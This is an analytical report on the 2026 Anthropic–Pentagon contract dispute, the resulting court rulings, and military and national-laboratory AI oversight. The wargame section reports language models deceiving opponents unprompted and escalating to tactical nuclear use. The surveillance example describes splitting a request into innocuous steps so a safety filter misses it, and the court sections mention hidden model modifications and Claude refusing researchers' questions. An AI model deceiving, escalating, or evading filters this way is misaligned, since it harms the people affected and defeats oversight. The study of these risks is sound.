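The dispute began that autumn, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering.

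Amodei refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons because, he argued, it was not yet reliable enough given the harm a mistake would do. He refused its use for surveillance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

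The public argument became less polite, though the emails stayed civil. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed them with the New York Times in February. The press quoted Hegseth saying he would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

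He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

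### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for routine tasks such as invoicing.

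Within days, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the Treasury removed it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of doing business with it.

Michael set out the justification later, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

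Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. He must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which ones he considered. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets agencies exclude a company as both a contractor and a subcontractor.

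Michael argued in his memorandum that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a war. He also complained that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, and had been hostile in the press.

The technical part of this case failed. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and cannot see what users type. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the department has tested it. The government stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could control an installed model remotely, and argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden modification. Lin replied that many suppliers of information technology pose the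 same risk.

The complaint about an approval role has more substance. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant to offer flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The complaint about active operations rested only on an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

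### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans before Lin in San Francisco, and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the appeals court challenges only the FASCSA notice, so each court ruled on a different legal power.

On 26 March, Lin suspended the bans and the section 3252 designation but left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory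 Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech without first giving it a chance to respond. She held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. The government conceded that no statute supported his order that contractors cut all commercial ties with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken little or no action.

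Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law firm explains that the majority read this statute as requiring no bad motive, only a reasonable judgement that the product posed a risk. Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like section 3252, required malice. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her saying the opposite, apparently because of a missing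 "not".)

The two rulings are compatible as readings of two statutes, but their accounts of the facts are much harder to reconcile. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin found that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's supposed objection to an operation, probably the executive's remark that Amodei had disowned. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also reasoned that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. The government, however, had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installation.

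Judges who defer to the Secretary on national security need only find his conclusion reasonable. Katsas's worry about unpredictability is sound, but it applies to every frontier model. It justifies excluding one supplier only if that supplier is more likely than the others to exploit the unpredictability or let it cause harm, and the evidence for that was weak.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national-security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, supported the request. They argued that a real risk assessment comes before the decision, whereas Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he signed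 the determination (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

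The request was still pending in late November. Going into December 2026, the FASCSA exclusion was in force and the section 3252 designation was not. Contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work remain exposed, because one valid designation is enough to exclude it.

Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post that quotes the interview. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, so he may have been describing the company's commercial policy. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to do, which did not rule out other uses. The wider government has been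 less strict. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, by about April.

### What other suppliers accepted

The court papers contain much less about Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal as Anthropic's collapsed, and the deal apparently included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his description is weak evidence of how the layer works, but it does suggest that OpenAI relied at least partly on technical means.

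Lin's account does not mention Google or xAI asking for any limits. Both supply GenAI.mil, for which the department had demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic. The January strategy required the same language in every AI contract by July, so both companies probably accepted it. Their employees may not all agree with that position, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

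| Terms | Limit on lawful use | What could enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | The contract, but Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model |
| The Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause | None | Nothing in the contract; only the department's lawyers, inspectors, Congress and the courts enforce the law itself |
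| GSA's draft of March 2026 | None, and the clause overrides the seller's terms | As above, for civilian agencies |
| GSA's draft of June 2026 | No licence for every lawful purpose, so a seller's policy may count again | The contract |
| OpenAI's deal of February 2026 | A "safety layer" of disputed value | Probably software, in part |

Lin called Anthropic's policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce technically. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

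Refusals trained into the weights apply wherever the model is deployed, but they are crude because the model has only the text or image it is given. That input usually doesn't show whether a person will approve a strike before it happens, or whether the names in a spreadsheet belong to Americans. Trained refusals also now carry a legal risk, since the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals as evidence for the designation. A supplier that enforces limits in software may be excluded, but limits that exist only in writing are nearly impossible to police on a classified network.

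### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that the military should be controlled by the elected President and the laws Congress writes. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, unelected executives such as Dario Amodei share in military decisions without answering for the results. The problem grows when the product is built into other companies' systems, because a commander may run into a restriction that nobody in the chain of command accepted.

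The best reply is that a company's refusal to supply a product for some purpose does not prevent the government from pursuing that purpose. Anthropic did not claim the power to stop the department from using another company's model to conduct surveillance or build autonomous weapons, and it offered to help with the switch. The department had other suppliers, as Hegseth said. Democratic control also means more than the judgement of the executive's lawyers. Congress can openly authorise the government to compel companies to supply a product, as it already has for some purposes in the Defense Production Act.

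This reply is weaker if only one company makes a model good enough for the job, or if all the capable companies adopt the same limits, because companies can then decide what the military can do by refusing to sell. According to the department, neither condition held in February 2026.

Anthropic makes two objections, and either could be right without the other. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Testing could settle that, and the department has a fair claim to run the tests and judge the results itself. Better models would also weaken this objection. The objection to surveillance, however, gets stronger as models improve, because a system that can accurately profile everyone in a country is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. Anthropic argues that the law was written when such profiling took too much labour to be practical.

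Congress should update outdated laws. A company's policy is a poor substitute because the company can change it at any time, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiation. Private limits might also reduce the pressure on Congress to act. But legislation takes years, and AI can be deployed in months. Until Congress acts, someone has to decide whether to provide the capability, and a supplier that declines leaves Congress's choices open.

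Both sides' arguments point to much the same remedy, ending the contract and buying from someone else, which Lin and the government agree the department may do. The government says it needed the designation because ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. That is a reasonable worry, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. The former officials fear that the precedent will deter developers from setting any safeguards. This may be too pessimistic about suppliers with many other customers, but a company that depends on defence work would hesitate to set them.

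### An example: bulk data on citizens

Suppose a military intelligence office buys phone-location records, purchase histories and advertising profiles on ten million Americans from a data broker. An analyst asks a model to link the records and list everyone who spends time near several military bases and seems short of money. The purpose is respectable, because foreign spies recruit people in debt.

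The request may well be lawful. The government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history, but agencies have long bought similar data on the open market, arguing that they don't need a warrant to do so. Courts have not fully settled the point, and intelligence agencies have their own rules for handling information about Americans. A department lawyer could probably approve the search, perhaps with limits on how long the office keeps the results.

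Under the any-lawful-use clause, that approval is sufficient, and the supplier has no contractual ground to object even if it learns of the request. GSA's March draft would have had the same effect for a civilian agency such as the Department of Homeland Security. Under the June revision, a seller's policy could apply again if the contract includes it.

Anthropic's policy would forbid the search on most readings, because the search covers millions of people who are not suspected of anything. A lawyer could argue that "mass surveillance" means continuous monitoring and that a single search of purchased records doesn't qualify. The policy would probably allow a search of the same data for one named suspect. In either case Anthropic would not see the prompt, so the policy would work only if the analyst or a supervisor knew about it and followed it.

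A software filter like OpenAI's safety layer might catch the analyst's original request. But the analyst could split the job into steps, asking the model to match two tables by device number, then count visits to a list of coordinates, then sort the result by estimated debt. Each step looks like ordinary office work, and the filter may be unable to identify whose data it is. An inspector general with access to the complete logs could piece the steps together, whatever the contract's terms.

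## Testing and supervising models in military and intelligence work

An authorisation to operate covers only security, so someone has to test separately whether the model does its job well, and keep checking once people rely on its answers. Between buying a model and using it, an office should define the task, test the model on realistic data, decide which errors are acceptable, train the users, keep logs, have people review the output, and be ready to withdraw the model.

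### From purchase to use

Suppose an intelligence office wants a model to search shipping records for smuggled missile parts. "Help analysts with shipping data" is too vague to test, but the office can test "flag every record that an experienced analyst would want to examine" by having analysts label a set of old records and comparing their labels with the model's. Almost any model looks good on tidy records, so the test set should be as messy as the records the model will search, with misspelt company names, missing fields, several languages and cargo that smugglers have misdescribed.

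The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of an error. The office can tolerate thousands of false alarms if each takes up five minutes of an analyst's time, but very few if each sends a boarding party to a ship. Missed shipments have different consequences, so the office needs separate limits for false alarms and misses. It should set both before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved.

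Users need to know where the model they use tends to fail. The Marine Corps has made a basic AI course mandatory for all troops, DefenseScoop reports. A general course is a reasonable start, but an analyst won't learn from it that the shipping model is weak on, for example, Turkish company names. Logs should record the model's version, its output and the reviewer's decision, so that staff can tell whether a new kind of mistake came from an update. Withdrawing a model requires a named person with the authority to switch it off, and staff who can still do the work without it.

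The Pentagon has written some of these practices into a rule for programmers. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified and to have a person approve any AI change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction covers only software, though a similar record would be at least as useful for an intelligence assessment.

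Testing and monitoring are less consistent in practice. Biometric Update lists early testing and continuous evaluation among the six main difficulties GAO found in federal AI purchases. In GAO's October survey of ten military AI projects, officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reported. Officials on six said they had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which is probably a good sign because teams that found no risks may not have looked for them.

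### How much work human review creates

Suppose the office has a million shipping records, of which 500 concern missile parts. The model flags 450 of those. It also flags 9,550 of the 999,500 harmless records, a false-positive rate of just under 1%. In all, it flags 10,000 records, or 1% of the total.

A supplier could truthfully call this model 99% accurate, because it classifies 990,400 of the million records correctly. But only 4.5% of the records it flags are genuine, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

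Reviewing the 10,000 flags at five minutes each takes about 833 hours. Ten analysts who each spend six hours a day on it would need 14 working days. If a million new records arrive every day, the office needs 139 analysts who do nothing else.

It would more likely shorten the reviews. At 30 seconds each, 14 analysts could keep up, but they would spend most of the day dismissing false alarms and have little time to notice a genuine case. Suppose they approve 95% of the genuine flags and 2% of the false ones. The final list then has about 428 genuine records and 191 harmless ones, so nearly a third of the entries are wrong even though a person has checked every one.

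A false-positive rate of 0.1% would cut the flags to about 1,450 and the five-minute reviews to 121 hours. But the office can usually reach that rate only by raising the model's threshold for flagging, which makes it miss more than 50 shipments. Misses are also hard to count. The 50 missed records are among 990,000 that the model didn't flag, so a random check of 1,000 would find none of them about 95% of the time. A better method is to plant records with known answers among the real ones and count how many the model catches. Planted records can also test the human reviewers.

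### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The current public edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

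Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. There is no agreed international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The procedures should ensure that the weapon works as intended, operates only within a set area, allows people to stop it, and withstands an enemy's attempts to manipulate it, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

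A frontier model that recommends a target to an officer doesn't engage it, so the senior reviews probably don't apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that this gap is growing. People tend to apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions, but software increasingly combines the sensor data and assigns the targets, and it could soon decide when to strike. The drone may simply follow instructions. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets by commanding weapons.

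That proposal is consistent with the directive, whose definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. But CSIS would also include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could cover a translation model or a fuel-planning agent, and senior officials who had to review hundreds of such systems would soon review them carelessly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead. It says that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic" systems, and that loose terms can cause dangerous oversights in deployment. Tightening the terms looks safer for now, provided the change makes clear who reviews software that passes targets straight to a weapon.

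In June 2026 Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and told it to review the text every year. The update should have settled the matter by now, but it was still pending in late July and no new edition appears to be public. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that compressed testing or limited human judgement.

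### The national-security memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but under common safeguards. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing people from a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, realistic testing and regular monitoring.

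The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. It still requires testing. Agencies must have AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, as the memorandum defines those terms. Reliable AI works as required under given conditions. Robust AI maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. The shipping model, for example, would be robust if it still found the missile parts after the smugglers had changed their paperwork. Controllable AI lets people monitor its operation and results, and correct it.

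The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the forces depend on. This protects commanders from losing a system because a supplier changes its mind, but it means the government has to notice when a model is failing and switch it off itself.

The department had to finish its weapons directive within 90 days, a month before the methods for checking compliance were due. The security agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit those standard methods for testing and verification. Agencies also had 120 days to develop a training curriculum and 90 days to produce a plan for computing facilities. The plan should include an AI test range if Congress funds it.

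Civil-liberties groups objected mainly to what the new memorandum leaves out. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. It holds commanders responsible at every level and forbids unlawful surveillance, but that ban adds no new restriction, and the memorandum omits the specific uses that Biden's framework had told officials to avoid. A governance policy for national-security systems was due in September and may restore some of that detail. A classified annex may do so too, but the public couldn't read it.

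### What the defence acts add

Presidents and secretaries can rewrite memoranda and directives on their own, so Congress has used the annual defence authorisation acts for oversight. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2025 act also makes it national policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons, and this policy remained in force after Biden's framework ended.

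The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires notice of waivers under the directive. It also gives the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up a team for assessing AI models and until June 2027 to produce a common framework, with standards for performance, testing and security. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon must field new models within 30 days of release, so it will install several generations of models before the framework exists.

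The most important provision here for fiscal year 2027 is section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, it would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. In the autumn only the Senate's version had this section, so the final act may drop it.

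Without waiting for the act, Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Two months later, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set near-term deadlines for the work, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They say the department will use performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that their letter gives no start date for operational testing.

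Combat is realistic enough to expose faults that don't appear on a test range. But it is a poor way to measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong people, because each error causes casualties and nobody can rerun the battle with different settings. Tests also lack independence if the command that wants a weapon runs them. Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983 largely for that reason, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

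### Who supervises inside the Pentagon

The department calls its general approach to trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". It adopted ethical principles in 2020 and six tenets in 2021, and in 2022 it divided the work into 64 lines of effort. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes how the CDAO writes the guidance and each military service or agency carries it out. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

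A working council is supposed to let these organisations share problems, but it didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said more collaboration might have eased difficulties they faced in that period. The council has resumed meeting but had no charter setting how often it should meet. The CDAO is also unlikely to fill the seven empty posts in its Responsible AI Division, because the office is restructuring after the department moved it down a level, from the Deputy Secretary to the undersecretary for research and engineering.

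The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report.

The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. According to GAO, the January strategy "clarified" that it means using models free from usage policies that limit lawful military applications. But a contract without such policies doesn't show that the model works. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, which would give testers something to measure.

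### What the military is known to use AI for

In February 2026 the department counted 378 AI uses, and officials have confirmed only some of them in any detail. The best documented is Maven, which identifies targets. In March, Deputy Secretary Feinberg made its current version, Maven Smart System, a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. Maven began in 2017, long before today's language models, and much of its work is recognising objects in images and video.

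Officials have also confirmed that AI is used for some office work, including reports to Congress. Emil Michael estimated that AI could draft such a report in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026).

In June the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents to help commanders with targeting, with "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The same day, Bloomberg reported that officials had approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the story, the doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

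Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and a Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that it has a new chapter on AI, so this is much firmer than a leak. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the two arrangements differ greatly, since an attack that a person must start doesn't happen if that person is tired or distracted, while a mistaken attack that a person only monitors goes ahead unless they notice the mistake in time. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

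The best-known claims about frontier models in combat rest on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Journal later reported that commands had used it during the strikes on Iran. The reports are plausible because Claude was on classified networks at the time, but they give little idea of what the model did, which could range from summarising intercepted messages to choosing bombing targets.

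### Experiments with simulated crises

Since outsiders can't examine real operations, researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers repeated this with five models and three opening situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

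All five models escalated at some point, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a military is unlikely to use knowingly. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept its basic method.

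Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

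At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though models sometimes reduced the violence. The models deceived each other without being told to, and threats provoked counter-threats more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

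The 95% figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's models were playing to win, could choose nuclear weapons from a menu and had nobody to persuade. A president has advisers and allies, commands officers who may object, and knows that real people will die. The models may also have been imitating the many novels and strategy texts in which such crises end badly. Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and changing the rules might alter the result a great deal.

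Human players also behave oddly in wargames, so comparing models with them is more informative than the raw rate. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how teams of national-security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many broad choices but differed in particular actions, and the models' behaviour depended on how the researchers set up the simulated discussion. A staff officer who used a model to predict people's reactions could be badly misled.

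Simulations are better at comparing models under identical conditions. If one model becomes much more aggressive as a deadline approaches and another doesn't, that difference is useful to a buyer even if neither model will ever command anything. A planning office could rerun the same simulated crisis after every model update to see whether the advice changes, but it would still need to find out what officers do with that advice.

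### How people use a model's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how much people trust AI advice, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew very little about AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and those with more knowledge judged it more accurately.

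The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and officers may behave differently because they have training, orders and a career to lose. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short compulsory course could make some of them more trusting. The Marine Corps could check by giving troops correct and deliberately wrong advice before and after the course and counting how often they accept each.

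## Bringing frontier models into the national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories want frontier models mainly for research, and they can offer developers more than a licence fee. The department's 17 laboratories employ over 87,000 people, according to *Science and Technology on a Mission* (Antoun, 2026). The government owns nearly all of them and pays contractors to run them. A company formed by the University of California and three engineering firms runs Lawrence Livermore in California, which has about 9,340 employees and an annual budget of $3.7 billion.

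The laboratories have large scientific machines, such as powerful lasers and particle accelerators, and decades of unpublished measurements from them. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia also hold the country's knowledge of how nuclear weapons work. The law restricts this knowledge to people with clearances, so a company needs the laboratories' specialists to write test questions about it and to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb.

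Companies have the models, the engineers who train them and enough money to keep buying the newest chips. A laboratory could probably train a good specialised model for its own data, but not a general one that keeps up with frontier models. Companies and laboratories have cooperated mainly through staff licences, joint research, installing a model on a laboratory's computer, and sharing the cost of a new computer.

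### Staff licences

With a staff licence, the model stays in a commercial data centre and employees use it over the internet. In July 2025, after a pilot, Anthropic extended Claude for Enterprise, its product for organisations, to all of Livermore's staff. Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the fields the licence would help. But FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that staff could not use Claude on the more sensitive unclassified data until another version was approved under FedRAMP High, the strictest federal security standard for unclassified cloud services. Livermore's scientists therefore could not use the licensed model on the laboratory's weapons data.

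Under ordinary business terms, the customer owns the model's output and the supplier may not train on it. If an employee's work with the model leads to an invention, the contractor that runs the laboratory can usually claim the patent, and the government keeps a free licence. The supplier's systems still process every prompt, so some laboratories have put their own software between their users and the supplier. Argonne, near Chicago, opened Argo, an internal interface to OpenAI's models, in 2024. Argo doesn't store or share user data, according to Business Wire.

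Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that staff at both Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley had access to Claude when the federal ban on Anthropic's products came in February 2026. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cited a spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Since Judge Lin's rulings, the ban no longer prevents Livermore from using Claude, though it is unclear how many of the original 10,000 licences are still active.

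### Joint research and the scientist test days

A joint research agreement suits work that neither side could do alone. At the laboratories, this is usually a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Each side normally owns what its own employees invent, and the company can negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's share. The government keeps the right to use the inventions. The partners can keep most results confidential for up to five years, and they agree in advance which data each will see.

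Announcements of cooperation are often much vaguer than that. Much of Anthropic's description of its partnership with the department under the Genesis Mission concerns "potential future arrangements".

The department also held the first "1,000 Scientist AI Jam" in early 2025, where scientists from several laboratories tried frontier models on research and national-security problems. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that week. In March, about 3,200 employees of the Livermore laboratory attended a similar event there. These events give a developer feedback from experts it could not easily hire, and also promote its models. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory began asking for newer models after companies demonstrated theirs at an AI Jam, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE National Labs Launch New AI Tools for Operational Efficiency*. Anthropic's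 later account of the two 2025 events includes no scores, so it doesn't show how well the models did.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

The third arrangement brings the model to the data. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. OpenAI and Microsoft were to install it together, and researchers at Livermore and Sandia would also have access, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network and announced on 28 August that it was running o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

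The installation took 210 days, about as long as the 203 days ChatGPT later needed to reach the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil. Los Alamos had the harder job because it had to move a supercomputer onto a classified network. Neither the laboratory nor the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department branch responsible for nuclear weapons, appears to have announced a newer model on Venado since. If o3 is still the only model there, weapons scientists are using one that is several generations old.

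OpenAI owns the model, but the prompts and answers stay on the government's network, where only people with the right clearances can read them. The laboratory would normally own the research results on the same terms as its other work. If Los Alamos retrains the model on weapons data, the new weights would probably be classified because they might reveal some of that data. OpenAI could then not take them back or use them in its products.

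### The new machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne

In October 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Lux and Discovery, both with AMD chips. AMD is sharing the cost of Lux with the government. TechInformed put the total for the two machines at more than $1 billion.

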